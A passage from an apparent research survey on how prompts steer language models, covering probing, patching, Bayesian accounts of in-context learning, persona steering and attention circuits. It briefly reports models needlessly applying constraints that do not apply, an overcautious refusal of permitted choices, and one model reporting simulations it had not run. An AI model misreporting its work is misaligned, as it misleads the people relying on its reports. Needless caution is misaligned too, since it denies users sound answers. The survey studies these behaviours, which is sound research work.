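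- Active: the constraint applies, but the prompt doesn't state it.
- Removed: the purpose or situation is different, so the constraint doesn't apply.
- Explicit: the prompt states the constraint.
- Salience control: the prompt has an extra clause, as in the explicit version, but the clause doesn't state the constraint.

Seven models did at least ten percentage points worse on the removed version than on the active one. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, was right 89% of the time when the constraint applied and 60% when it didn't, which suggests that it tends to choose the more cautious option. Two models showed the opposite pattern. GPT-OSS-120B was right 69% of the time when the constraint applied and 87% when it didn't, so it missed a constraint more often than it applied one needlessly. The other five did about equally well on both versions.

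### Knowledge, symmetry, routing and repair

To find out why models miss constraints, the study examined the internal representations of Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B. It set four conditions and tested each at the layer where a probe worked best.

| Condition | Test | Qwen3-14B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Can a probe tell active prompts from removed ones in new scenarios? | 94.5% correct | 88.0% correct |
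| Symmetry | Is the probe about equally accurate on both versions? | 1.1-point gap | 2.4-point gap |
| Routing | Does the probe's score go up with the model's preference for the right answer? | Correlation 0.13 | Correlation 0.22 |
| Repair | Does patching in a hidden state from the explicit prompt improve the answer to the active one? | +6.4 nats | −0.07 nats |

A nat is a unit of log-probability, like the bits used for surprisal but based on the natural logarithm. The patching test measures how strongly a model prefers the right answer:

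gap = ln P(right answer) − ln P(wrong answer)

Adding x nats to the gap multiplies the odds of the right answer by eˣ. In Qwen3-14B, patching raised the average gap from 1.40 to 7.78, so the odds were about 4 to 1 before and 2,400 to 1 after. In GPT-OSS-20B, patching made no real difference. The gap went from 0.49 to 0.42, so the odds were about 1.6 to 1 before and 1.5 to 1 after.

Both models met the first two conditions. Neither reached the 0.30 correlation that the researchers had set in advance as the threshold for routing, and only Qwen3-14B passed the repair test. The researchers conclude that both models encode the constraint but often fail to route it into the decision, and that in GPT-OSS-20B the encoded constraint has no causal effect. The correlation establishes little by itself, since it was lower in Qwen3-14B than in GPT-OSS-20B, yet patching had a large effect in Qwen3-14B and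 none in GPT-OSS-20B.

The patch is also hard to interpret because it replaced the whole hidden state at the last position of the prompt, about two-thirds of the way through Qwen3-14B. After a prompt that states the constraint, that state may already make "drive" more likely, so the patch could be transferring the answer rather than the constraint. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) raises a similar concern about probes, which may detect an output that is already determined instead of the reasoning that led to it. However, when the researchers patched the removed prompts, where "drive" would be wrong, the gap fell by only 0.84 nats. This counts against simple copying, which should have lowered the gap much more.

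The null result in GPT-OSS-20B isn't conclusive either. The researchers patched one position at one layer, and they note that patching several layers might succeed. GPT-OSS-20B also normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, so its preference immediately after the prompt may be a poor guide to its eventual answer.

### Could the probe be reading the wording?

The probe learned to separate active prompts from removed ones, but these differ in more than the constraint. In one pair, the active prompt is about getting a car washed before a road trip, while the removed prompt is about a gift card for a friend's birthday. Li and colleagues audited 100 such pairs from their first benchmark and found that the two versions differed in length by 10.2 words on average. Only 4 pairs met their standard for a minimal pair, which requires a difference of at most two words and at least 80% character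 similarity.

The companion study probably used pairs of this kind, because Claude Opus 4.6's scores of 89% and 60% are close to its scores on the first benchmark (89% and 63%) and far from its scores on a later set of carefully matched pairs (100% and 82%). Testing the probe on new scenarios stops it from relying on a phrase like "gift card", but not from learning that removed prompts tend to differ in length or to involve a certain type of errand. The symmetry test doesn't rule this out, because a probe that used such cues would do equally well on both versions.

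The results at different layers also suggest that the probe may be relying on wording. In GPT-OSS-20B, it was 82% accurate after two layers and 87.5% after four, close to its peak. Kwon's probe followed the same pattern when the wording revealed the intent. In Qwen3-14B, accuracy rose more slowly, from 77% after two layers to 94.5% at layer 27, so wording is less likely to explain the whole result. Even so, 94.5% is better treated as an upper limit on how well the model encodes the constraint.

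The later set of pairs would allow a much better test. Li and colleagues changed a single fact in each scenario, kept the average length difference to a quarter of a word, and had people confirm that the change reversed the sensible answer. They propose probing and patching on such pairs as a next step.

### Prompts that make a model check for constraints

The companion study also tested four additions to the prompt on ten models: instructions to think step by step, to list the conditions necessary for the goal, to break the goal into steps, or to imagine that the most prominent resource in the question was unavailable. None of them named a principle of conversation such as Grice's maxims, which other researchers have tried. On average, accuracy rose by only 1 to 4 percentage points when the constraint applied and fell by 42 to 48 points when it didn't. The study's explanation is that each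 addition makes the model mention the constraint, and the model then applies it whether or not it is relevant.

This would be an important warning about prompting, but Li and colleagues found nothing like it when they tried the same additions on the carefully matched pairs. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model wrongly applied an absent constraint:

| Model | Step by step, companion study | Step by step, matched pairs | List conditions, companion study | List conditions, matched pairs |
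|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.4 | 1.3 | 35.1 | −2.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 56.9 | 1.3 | 53.4 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.8 | 0.3 | 44.7 | 4.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 63.7 | −0.5 | 54.4 | −1.3 |

The different scenarios probably can't account for gaps this large. Another result in the companion study points to a measurement problem. When the researchers tried to vary how much the models reasoned, DeepSeek R1 was right on 17 to 20% of removed prompts, compared with 76% in the main test. But DeepSeek R1 has no setting for the amount of reasoning, so the requests to vary it had no effect, and something else must have differed between the two runs. The same table gives Claude Opus 4.6 an accuracy of −2% in one condition, which is impossible.

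Grading is the most likely cause. The companion study used a language model as the judge. Li and colleagues showed that a judge told about a scenario's constraint may enforce it even in the version where it doesn't apply. In their check, such a judge marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong when the constraint had been removed from the prompt, while a judge that saw only the question, the right answer and the response made no errors. For the matched pairs, they avoided the problem by having models choose between two options and reading the choice automatically.

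The evidence so far suggests that these additions usually do little harm and little good. Only one of 12 planned comparisons on the matched pairs showed a reliable improvement, a gain of about 4 points for DeepSeek R1 when it broke the goal into steps. The one serious harm came from telling DeepSeek R1 to imagine the resource unavailable, which made it apply absent constraints 31 points more often.

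### Encoded but outweighed

Lu and colleagues found a gap between a probe's accuracy and a model's answers for sentences like "John promised Mary to leave". They note at least two possible explanations. The model may not use what it encodes, or the probe may have found a pattern that only correlates with the information the model uses. In their experiments, adding a vector based on the probe had no effect, but patching whole hidden states at particular layers did. If they had tried only the vector, they might have concluded that those hidden states had no influence on the answer.

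Both explanations assume that the information the probe found had no effect. Li and colleagues have behavioural evidence for a third possibility, that the information has an effect but something else outweighs it. They measured how strongly seven models preferred walking to driving at various distances, both for a car wash and for a coffee shop. At 10 metres, Qwen3-14B preferred walking by 17.8 nats for the coffee shop and by 11.8 nats for the car wash. The purpose of the trip had shifted the preference 6 nats towards driving, the correct answer, but this was far too little to outweigh the short distance. All seven models shifted in the same direction, though the coffee-shop questions also differed in wording. Kwon's results fit this explanation too, since three models offered less feedback to senders who didn't want it, but still too much.

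Neither project shows that a model relies on the direction its probe found. Removing that direction from the hidden states would be a more direct test, but even that could mislead. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of medical questions, about 88% of the signal the researchers wanted to isolate overlapped with computation needed for the task, and erasing that signal lowered accuracy by 3.6 points. If erasing the intent made a model's replies worse in general, a smaller difference between the two kinds of sender would be weak evidence that the model had relied on that direction to tell them apart.

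## How a prompt shifts a model towards one kind of text

A model uses the same weights whether a prompt asks for a lease or a diary entry, but the outputs have little in common. The usual explanation starts with the training text, which mixes contracts, diaries, recipes and much else. A model predicts the next token better if it can identify the kind of document it is processing.

### Why training rewards recognizing documents

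Suppose half of the training documents are contracts and half are diaries. After "the party", the next word is "shall" 40% of the time in contracts and "was" 40% of the time in diaries, and neither word follows the phrase in the other type of document. A model that ignores everything before "the party" can at best give each word a probability of 20%. A model that uses the earlier text to identify the document type can give the right word 40%, which lowers that word's surprisal from 2.3 bits to 1.3. Training favours weight changes that produce such reductions, so the model can learn to distinguish contracts from diaries without labels.

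*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) demonstrated the effect with an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, a third believe a different set, and a third believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Each unsigned article lists ten statements its author believes. Andreas trained an LSTM, an older kind of network than a transformer, on 10,000 articles. A linear probe on the hidden state at the fifth token identified the type of author 98% of the time.

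That may be about the highest accuracy possible. If each token is one statement and the two sets are equally large and don't overlap, an author who believes everything will draw five statements in a row from a single set 1 time in 16. Even a perfect reader would then mistake that author for one of the others, so it would score about 98% overall. The information about the author also affected the output. When Andreas started the network from the average hidden state for one type of author, it generated that type's statements 89% of the time.

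Something similar happens with real text. Andreas describes an LSTM that other researchers trained on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. A single neuron came to track whether a review was favourable, and it predicted with 92% accuracy whether film reviews had high or low ratings. Fixing the neuron at an extreme value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews.

### The prompt as evidence

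Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, turned this idea into a mathematical account of prompting. They call the hidden property that shapes a document its latent concept. In their example, a prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then begins a sentence about Marie Curie. GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability. On their account, the examples make it probable that the text follows the pattern of short biographies, in which a nationality comes after a name. The prediction averages over all the concepts, weighted by how probable the prompt makes each one:

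p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) · p(concept | prompt)

The weights follow Bayes' rule, so p(concept | prompt) is proportional to p(prompt | concept) · p(concept). The prior, p(concept), is the concept's probability before the prompt.

A few-shot prompt differs from most documents, though, because it joins separate examples. In a real biography, "German" is more likely to be followed by "physicist" than by "Mahatma Gandhi". Each join is improbable under every concept and could make the wrong concept seem more likely. Xie and colleagues studied this problem by treating documents as the output of hidden Markov models, which move through a chain of hidden states and emit a token from each. The concept sets the probabilities of moving from one state to another.

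Xie and colleagues then compared the right concept with each rival. If r is the average log-likelihood ratio per example between a rival and the right concept, then n examples multiply the rival's relative weight by eⁿʳ. With r = −0.5, ten examples cut that weight to less than 1% of its starting value. They proved that r stays negative as long as the information each example contains about the concept outweighs the distortion from the joins between examples. Longer examples help because they contain more information per join. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that this result applies to an ideal predictor under particular assumptions, not to arbitrary prompts in ordinary language.

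To test the idea on actual networks, Xie and colleagues built a synthetic dataset called GINC, with five concepts and 1,000 documents totalling about 10 million tokens. Small transformers and LSTMs trained on GINC completed prompts more accurately when the prompts contained more or longer examples. Extra examples made no difference to a transformer trained on only one concept. Nor did they help when the training text was random but contained every possible pair of neighbouring tokens. The ability to learn from examples in the prompt therefore depended on having several concepts to choose between.

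Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. In one version of the dataset, prompts with a few examples gave worse results than prompts with none, which the researchers attribute to the unfamiliar format of the prompt.

The transformer also failed on prompts from concepts absent from its training data. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes "skill recognition", which is choosing among familiar patterns, from "skill learning", which is acquiring a new pattern from the prompt. Xie and colleagues' account covers only recognition. Large models can do some of both. In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023), they learned truly novel tasks from a prompt. For a target discourse such as a news report or a lease, recognition probably matters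 much more than learning, because the training data contains many examples.

### A legal register, one example at a time

Suppose that a model initially gives a legal register a probability of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, and that each legal example in the prompt triples the odds:

odds after n examples = (1/99) × 3ⁿ

After four examples, the odds are 81 to 99, a probability of 45%. After five, they are 243 to 99, or 71%. From zero to seven examples, the probabilities are 1, 3, 8, 21, 45, 71, 88 and 96%. Each example adds ln 3 (about 1.1) to the log odds, but the probability rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again.

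The model's probability for each next word is an average across registers, weighted by the probability of each register. Suppose "shall" has a probability of 30% in legal text and 1% elsewhere. If the legal register has a probability of 45% after four examples, the probability of "shall" is 0.45 × 30% + 0.55 × 1%, or 14%. If the model generates "shall", that word becomes part of the context and raises the probability of the legal register from 45% to 96%, because it is 30 times as likely in legal text. This helps to explain why a model usually settles into one register instead of alternating between two.

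An instruction can also be evidence of what kind of text will follow. If "Draft a clause for a lease" is a thousand times as likely to come before legal text as before other text, that instruction alone raises the probability of legal text from 1% to 91%. Chatbots probably respond even more strongly, because their developers train them to follow instructions.

The calculation assumes that the examples are independent once the register is known, so one example gives no further information about the next. Five clauses from the same lease break this assumption because they share a landlord, a layout and a drafting style. The first clause makes the others easier to predict, so each later clause should multiply the odds by less than three.

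### Diminishing returns and steering

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, fitted a version of this calculation to real models. In their formula, N is the number of examples and m is the strength of a steering vector:

log posterior odds = b + γN^(1−α) + a·m

The constant b is the log prior odds, and γ measures how much evidence the examples provide. Every example counts fully if α is zero, but each adds less than the one before if α is between zero and one. Steering adds the same amount however many examples the prompt contains, so Bigelow and colleagues interpret it as a change in the prior.

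For the legal register, the formula gives these probabilities if the first example still triples the odds:

| Examples | Independent evidence (α = 0) | Diminishing evidence (α = 0.5) | Diminishing evidence, with steering that multiplies the odds by 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 8% |
| 1 | 3% | 3% | 21% |
| 4 | 45% | 8% | 45% |
| 9 | 99.5% | 21% | 71% |
| 16 | Nearly 100% | 45% | 88% |
| 25 | Nearly 100% | 71% | 96% |

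With diminishing evidence, the legal register becomes more likely than not after 18 examples, or after 5 with steering.

The main experiments used five personas, which were sets of traits or opinions that the models rarely express by default. For each persona, the researchers had 1,000 questions about whether the model would make a given statement. They put up to 128 questions with the persona's answers into the prompt, steered the model with a difference-of-means vector, and recorded the model's probability of giving the persona's answer to a new question.

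The probabilities followed S-shaped curves, both as N^(1−α) grew and as steering got stronger. Steering towards the persona shifted the curve so that the model needed fewer examples to adopt it. The correlation between the formula's predictions and held-out data, averaged across the five personas, was 0.98 for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-70B, and 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B. It was lower, at 0.87, for traits that models already tend to express. Llama-3.1-70B needed only a few examples to adopt a persona.

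These fits are impressive, but the test was fairly easy. The held-out data came from new steering strengths, most of them close to ones used in the fitting, rather than from new personas. The researchers also fitted four constants to averages over many prompts. The results are good evidence that log odds add up in roughly this way, but a network could produce such curves without representing a prior or a likelihood. The researchers added the discount α because earlier work had found that a model's predictions improve with context according to a power law, not because it follows from Bayes' rule.

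Their interpretation of steering fits Kwon's finding that the acknowledgment vector suppressed feedback whether or not the sender wanted it, since a change in the prior would have the same effect. But the interpretation has limits. With very strong steering, the models' answers approached 50% even after many examples, and steering had no clear effect in another model, phi-4-mini.

### Tests that contradict Bayesian updating

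A Bayesian predictor gains no information from data it generates itself. Suppose a model sees 50 coin flips, 15 of them heads, and gives the next flip a 31% chance of heads. If it generates 25 more flips and predicts again, its prediction will rise in some runs and fall in others, but the average over many runs should still be 31%. Statisticians call this the martingale property. It must hold for any Bayesian predictor that treats the order of the flips as irrelevant.

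Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models for Bayesian behaviour. After 50 observed coin flips and 25 generated ones, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, with GPT-4 the main exception. Violations were more common after 100 generated flips. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. On short texts about patients' symptoms, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed. They conclude that in-context learning isn't Bayesian.

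Their evidence rules out exact Bayesian updating for data whose order doesn't matter. It is weaker evidence against the idea that a model infers what kind of document it is in, because order matters in most documents. A perfect Bayesian trained on real text might expect the later part of a list to differ from the earlier part, and would then fail this test. Xie and colleagues' theory also treats documents as chains in which each state depends on the one before. Long runs also magnify small errors. A model with a 1% chance of an error at each step has a 63% chance of making at least one in 100 steps. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) raises the concern that, when a test uses only sampled outputs, the effects of sampling can be confused with changes in the model's underlying probabilities.

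In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that models aren't exactly Bayesian and measure the extra surprisal per prediction compared with an ideal Bayesian. The difference was small. After 256 examples with two possible outcomes, it was 0.020 bits for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.011 bits for the 14-billion-parameter version. With four possible outcomes, it was about twice as high.

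However, the test is least demanding at 256 examples, because simple counting then gives almost the same predictions as Bayes' rule. On a harder task, predicting a number from two others, Qwen2.5-7B lost 0.67 bits after 25 examples and 0.32 after 100. The stronger evidence comes from short prompts with two or four outcomes, where the predictions from counting and Bayes' rule differ most and the models' predictions were closer to those from Bayes' rule.

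Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, ran a test closer to ordinary prompting. One of their prompts is about a favourite author, either Shakespeare or Austen. They compared the probability the model assigned to a remark about liking "social observers" when the speaker admired one author with the probability when the speaker admired the other. By Bayes' rule, adding the remark to the prompt should multiply the odds between the two names by the ratio of these probabilities.

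Across 6,460 comparisons, expected and actual shifts in log odds had a correlation of 0.74 in the largest Qwen 2.5 model tested, and larger models generally did better. But in every model, the log odds shifted less than expected. In that Qwen model, they shifted by about 0.48 of the expected amount on average, so evidence that should have tripled the odds would have multiplied them by about 1.7. The study covered only models without instruction training, with up to 14 billion parameters.

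The content of the examples does matter. In *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (2025), models became steadily more certain as the prompt gave them more informative examples, but showed little or no such change when the researchers shuffled the labels or hid the examples. But examples may not all influence a model equally. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* found that labels closer to the new question had more influence, and that examples could not fully overcome associations from pretraining. Enough consistent evidence should eventually outweigh a strong prior. It did so at least to some extent in Bigelow and colleagues' experiments, where Llama-3.1-8B learned to use scrambled sentiment labels after many examples.

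Models can also do Bayesian calculations explicitly. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked models to identify invented proteins from experimental results and supplied all the necessary probabilities. Without reasoning, the models' final probability for the right protein was at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian's. With reasoning, Gemma-4-31B matched the ideal. On a version with no exact solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported simulations it hadn't run, but matched the ideal once it could execute code. These results are evidence that models can work through Bayes' rule in writing, but they don't show whether the hidden states do anything similar when a prompt is merely worded like a lease.

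The Bayesian account is therefore most useful as an approximation. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a Bayesian model can help explain a system that is only roughly Bayesian, partly because the ways the system departs from the model are informative. Here, the departures suggest that a prompt's examples usually have less effect than independent evidence would, and that their effect depends on their position.

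### Authors, characters and programs

Xie and colleagues' theory leaves open what a concept is in real text. Andreas proposes that a model infers properties of the agent behind the text, including beliefs, desires and intentions. To continue an essay that offers evidence that rutabagas are sentient, a model has to predict what else someone with that false and rare belief would say. The inference can fail. In one of Andreas's examples, GPT-3 continued a story by someone who had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died by adding that the mother had always made it for them when they were a child, which no coherent author would write.

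This picture suits pragmatic meaning well, because implicatures depend on what a speaker intends, but it suits the conventions of a register less well. For example, a lease's layout reveals little about its drafter's beliefs, and a model could learn that layout without inferring anything about an author.

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) describe a chatbot as playing a character that the prompt outlines and the conversation fills in. An actor normally knows the part in advance, so they refine this picture and describe the model as a simulator that maintains a distribution of characters consistent with the text so far. Each new piece of text narrows that distribution.

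Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. A chatbot asked to think of an object doesn't have to choose one. It can give answers that are consistent with each other and name an object that fits them at the end. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) uses the same game to test whether a model's probabilities drift from one target to another while its answers stay consistent. Shanahan and colleagues note that a chatbot could avoid the problem by recording its choice in a hidden monologue, which reasoning models can now do.

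The simulator picture combines easily with the Bayesian account. In the legal example, the register was still uncertain at 45%, and a single "shall" nearly settled it. But calling the possible authors "characters" doesn't explain how a network narrows them down, and Shanahan and colleagues don't claim that the network represents them explicitly. Andreas does claim that models form such representations and that these affect the output, which probes and interventions can test. Shanahan and colleagues also focus on models before fine-tuning, whereas a modern chatbot has a strong default character, which in Bayesian terms is a prior that the prompt has to outweigh.

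In *How I think about LLM prompt engineering*, François Chollet uses a different analogy, which he presents as only a mental model. He compares a language model to a database of millions of small programs stored in a continuous space. In "rewrite the following poem in the style of Shakespeare", the request to rewrite in a style is the key that retrieves a program, and "Shakespeare" and the poem are its inputs. A slightly different wording retrieves a neighbouring program that behaves slightly differently, so finding a good prompt requires a search. The analogy helps to explain how a model can combine a familiar style with a poem it has never seen, but not why the tenth example should add less than the first.

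Chollet argues that if models understood their instructions, replacing "rewrite" with "rephrase" wouldn't matter, because both words describe the same task. But the two words may appear in different kinds of document, so a model that infers the kind of document would also respond to them differently. A better test would use two wordings that appear equally often in each kind of document. If they still produced consistently different output, Chollet's analogy would explain the difference more easily than the Bayesian account.

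## The attention heads and vectors that carry information from examples to the answer

The Bayesian account predicts how a prompt's examples should change a model's output, but not which parts of the network make the change. Consider a prompt that labels remarks about restaurants:

- The fish was raw in the middle -> bar
- We laughed all evening -> foo
- The bill was wrong twice -> bar
- We left before dessert ->

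The best answer is "bar", because leaving before dessert implies a complaint. Nothing in the training text connects "bar" with complaints, so the model has to get the connection from the prompt. It makes its prediction at the last arrow, and only attention can bring information there from the earlier lines.

### Induction heads

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that most in-context learning depends on induction heads, which continue patterns that have already occurred in the text. If the text so far is A B C A B, an induction head raises the probability of C because C followed B the first time.

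When a sequence contains B followed by C and ends in another B, an induction head predicts C. It depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which attends from each token to the one before it and copies information forward, so the hidden state at C includes the information that B came before it. At the final B, the induction head attends mostly to positions that follow an earlier B. C is the only one, so the head copies C into the prediction. A single-layer model can't do this because the induction head uses the previous-token head's output.

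Exact copying wouldn't solve the restaurant prompt. The earlier arrows were followed by "bar", "foo" and "bar", so an exact induction head would favour "bar" by two to one whatever the new sentence meant. Olsson and colleagues suggested that large models also have "fuzzy" induction heads, which match similar items instead of identical ones.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports causal evidence from small models, where removing induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning. Its evidence for large models is mainly correlational. The paper measures in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which isn't the same as accuracy on a few-shot prompt.

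### Task vectors and function vectors

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tested whether a model condenses its examples into one vector. In their illustration, a prompt pairs "Apple" with "Red" and "Lime" with "Green", then ends with an irrelevant new item, "Plum", and an arrow. They saved the hidden state at that final arrow, from a layer partway through the network, as the task vector. They then gave the model only "Corn" and an arrow, and replaced the arrow's hidden state at the same layer with the task vector. The vector couldn't contain the answer for corn because it came from a prompt that didn't mention corn.

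Across 18 tasks and seven models, inserting the vector without any examples kept about 80 to 90% of the accuracy the models had with examples in the prompt. With neither, they kept only 10 to 20%. The vector could also override examples. When the prompt showed verbs changing to the past tense but the inserted vector came from examples of "-ing" forms, the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time.

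Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, identified the heads that carry such information. They averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task, then ran the model on prompts with shuffled answers, which hide the task. Restoring one head's average output at a time gave each head a score:

score(head) = P(right answer, with the head restored) − P(right answer, without it)

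The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the highest-scoring heads. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, Todd and colleagues used ten of the 448 heads. They added the vector to the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, about a third of the way through the layers, whereas Hendel and colleagues replaced a hidden state. The table shows average accuracy on six tasks, such as giving antonyms or capital cities.

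| Model | Shuffled examples | With function vector | No examples | With function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39% | 91% | 6% | 58% |
| GPT-NeoX | 33% | 91% | 7% | 57% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 52% | 97% | 8% | 84% |

These figures cover only items the model got right with ten proper examples, so they measure how much of its few-shot ability the vector restores.

The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. After "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J gave an antonym 0.3% of the time without the antonym vector and 67.7% with it. Adding a vector in the late layers had much less effect, so the vector seems to trigger computation in the layers that follow it. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes an inserted task vector as acting like a single representative example.

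The information may also occupy only a small part of the hidden state. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, corrupted the examples in prompts about factual relations, then patched in parts of the hidden state from the intact prompts. In Llama-3-8B, patching about 70 of the 4,096 dimensions restored 78.8% of the lost accuracy, while patching all the others restored none.

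### Which heads matter more

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored induction heads by their attention on repeated sequences of random tokens, and function-vector heads by Todd and colleagues' method. They then replaced the outputs of the highest-scoring heads of each kind with averages and measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples per prompt.

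Induction heads and function-vector heads rarely overlapped, but heads that scored high on one measure tended to score fairly high on the other. Yin and Steinhardt therefore also removed each kind while keeping the top 2% of the other. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads this way lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still lowered it substantially. In the smallest model, removing either kind had about the same effect.

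Most of the conflict with Olsson and colleagues comes from the choice of measure. When the measure compared the 500th and 50th tokens, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads in all but the smallest models. The two kinds of head may also be related, because many function-vector heads began as induction heads earlier in training, while none changed in the other direction.

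The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because the researchers selected them for their effect on few-shot answers but selected induction heads only for a pattern of attention. Using different tasks for selection and testing reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The induction score is also measured on random tokens, which have no meaning, so it would probably miss a head that matches one complaint with another. The results are strong evidence against exact copying as the main mechanism in larger models, but not against the fuzzy version.

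### The route through a labelling prompt

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traces the full path from the examples to the answer for prompts like the restaurant one. The study used Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, all without instruction training. Most prompts had four to twelve examples, each a short sentence with one of two labels.

In the restaurant prompt, the process would go as follows:

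1. At each label, heads in the middle layers copy in the class of the sentence before it. The hidden state at the first "bar" then records both "bar" and a complaint.
2. At the last arrow, other heads work out that the new sentence is a complaint too.
3. "Reader" heads in the upper layers attend from the arrow to labels that followed complaints, and copy "bar".
4. Later layers turn what the readers collected into a higher score for "bar".

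The reader heads are in effect induction heads that match a sentence's class instead of a particular token, much as Olsson and colleagues had suggested.

The best evidence comes from patching attention keys and values separately. Keys help determine how much weight a position gets, and values determine what a head copies from it. Gao and Gao changed their prompts in two ways and patched only the keys or only the values at the labels, for the eight most selective reader heads in Qwen3-4B. Effects are in nats, and negative numbers mean that the patch moved the answer in the same direction as the full change.

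| Change to the prompt | Patching keys | Patching values |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange the two labels throughout | +0.56 | −2.16 |
| Replace one sentence with one of the other class | −0.55 | +0.10 |

So the reader heads find a label by the class of its sentence and copy the label's identity. Replacing a sentence with another of the same class and length barely changed the answer.

Each of Qwen's roughly 90 readers has little effect on its own. Removing any one lowered the model's preference for the right label by at most 0.09 nats, but removing 20 together lowered it by 0.74 nats, enough to eliminate the average preference of 0.68 nats on those prompts.

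Gao and Gao also tested whether the heads they had identified were sufficient, by replacing the outputs of all other heads at the last arrow. With 79 of the model's 1,152 heads left, it kept about 60% of its preference for the right label. With 189 left, it preferred the right label more strongly than the full model did. They call the circuit complete, but an exact account of the model should match its preference rather than exceed it. The test also left every earlier position untouched, so it checks only how the model reads the labels, not how it builds the records at those positions.

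### What switches the lookup on

Most text contains no labelled examples, so copying a label after every arrow would usually be a mistake. Gao and Gao found that the models use a repeated label as a cue to copy. Qwen gave the right label about 20% of the time with one example per class, 60 to 80% with two, and 96% with six. The model can still retrieve a label that occurs only once if another label repeats, so the two "bar" lines would also help it to use "foo".

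Attention weights have to sum to one, so a reader with nothing to copy still has to attend somewhere. It usually attends to the first token of the prompt. A simplified form of Gao and Gao's formula for a reader's attention to the matching labels is

share = n·eᴸ / (n·eᴸ + (N − n) + c)

Here n is the number of matching labels, N is the total number of labels, L is a matching label's attention score relative to the others, and c covers the rest of the prompt, including the first token. In the restaurant prompt, n = 2 and N = 3. If eᴸ = 3 and c = 2, the two "bar" labels get 6/9 of the attention and "foo" gets 1/9. The repeated-label signal works mainly by reducing attention to the first token. Without it, c might be 43, and the "bar" labels' share would fall to 12%.

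The formula fitted most readers on twelve-example prompts but overestimated their attention to matching labels on eighteen-example prompts. One head gave 18% of its attention to six matching labels and 19% to nine. If that is typical, adding examples mostly spreads a fixed amount of attention over more labels, which could help explain why each new example tends to have less effect than the one before.

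Examples could also attach labels only to distinctions the model already encoded. The model could learn labels for implied sentiment, but not for whether a word had an odd or even number of letters. Adding the missing distinction to the hidden states by hand raised accuracy on such prompts from 50% to 71%. This suggests that the examples in a few-shot prompt about implicature can show a model which distinction to use but can't supply one that its hidden states lack.

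### Why the most recent label has an advantage

The readers attend more to recent examples. In Qwen, the attention score rises by 0.5 to 0.85 nats from the first label to the last, so the last label gets about 1.6 to 2.3 times as much attention as an otherwise similar first one. If the new restaurant remark were praise, "foo" would be at a disadvantage because "bar" is both more frequent and more recent in the examples.

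About two dozen other heads, which Gao and Gao call brakes, lower the score of the most recent label. Removing them biased the model towards that label, but also increased its average preference for the right label by 1.39 nats, raising the odds from about 2 to 1 to about 8 to 1. The brakes therefore reduce the bias but also make the model much less confident in the right label.

The correction works only on average. Reordering the examples left the mean preference unchanged but shifted the preference by more than one nat on half of the prompts. The mean preference is only 0.68 nats, so a shift of that size can reverse the answer, which helps explain why the order of examples affects results. It is also unclear how training produces the brakes. Gao and Gao expected fine-tuning on prompts with many examples to strengthen them, but 400 training steps left them about the same.

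### How single examples add up

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, examined how separate examples combine into one function vector. They restricted attention so that the last position could draw on only one example and the new item, which gave a separate vector vᵢ for each example. They then approximated the function vector of the whole prompt as a weighted sum:

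v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

The researchers fitted one weight for each position in the list across a whole batch of prompts. In Gemma-2-2B, the cosine between the sum and the true vector averaged at least 0.925. The sum also had most of the true vector's effect when they added it to prompts without examples.

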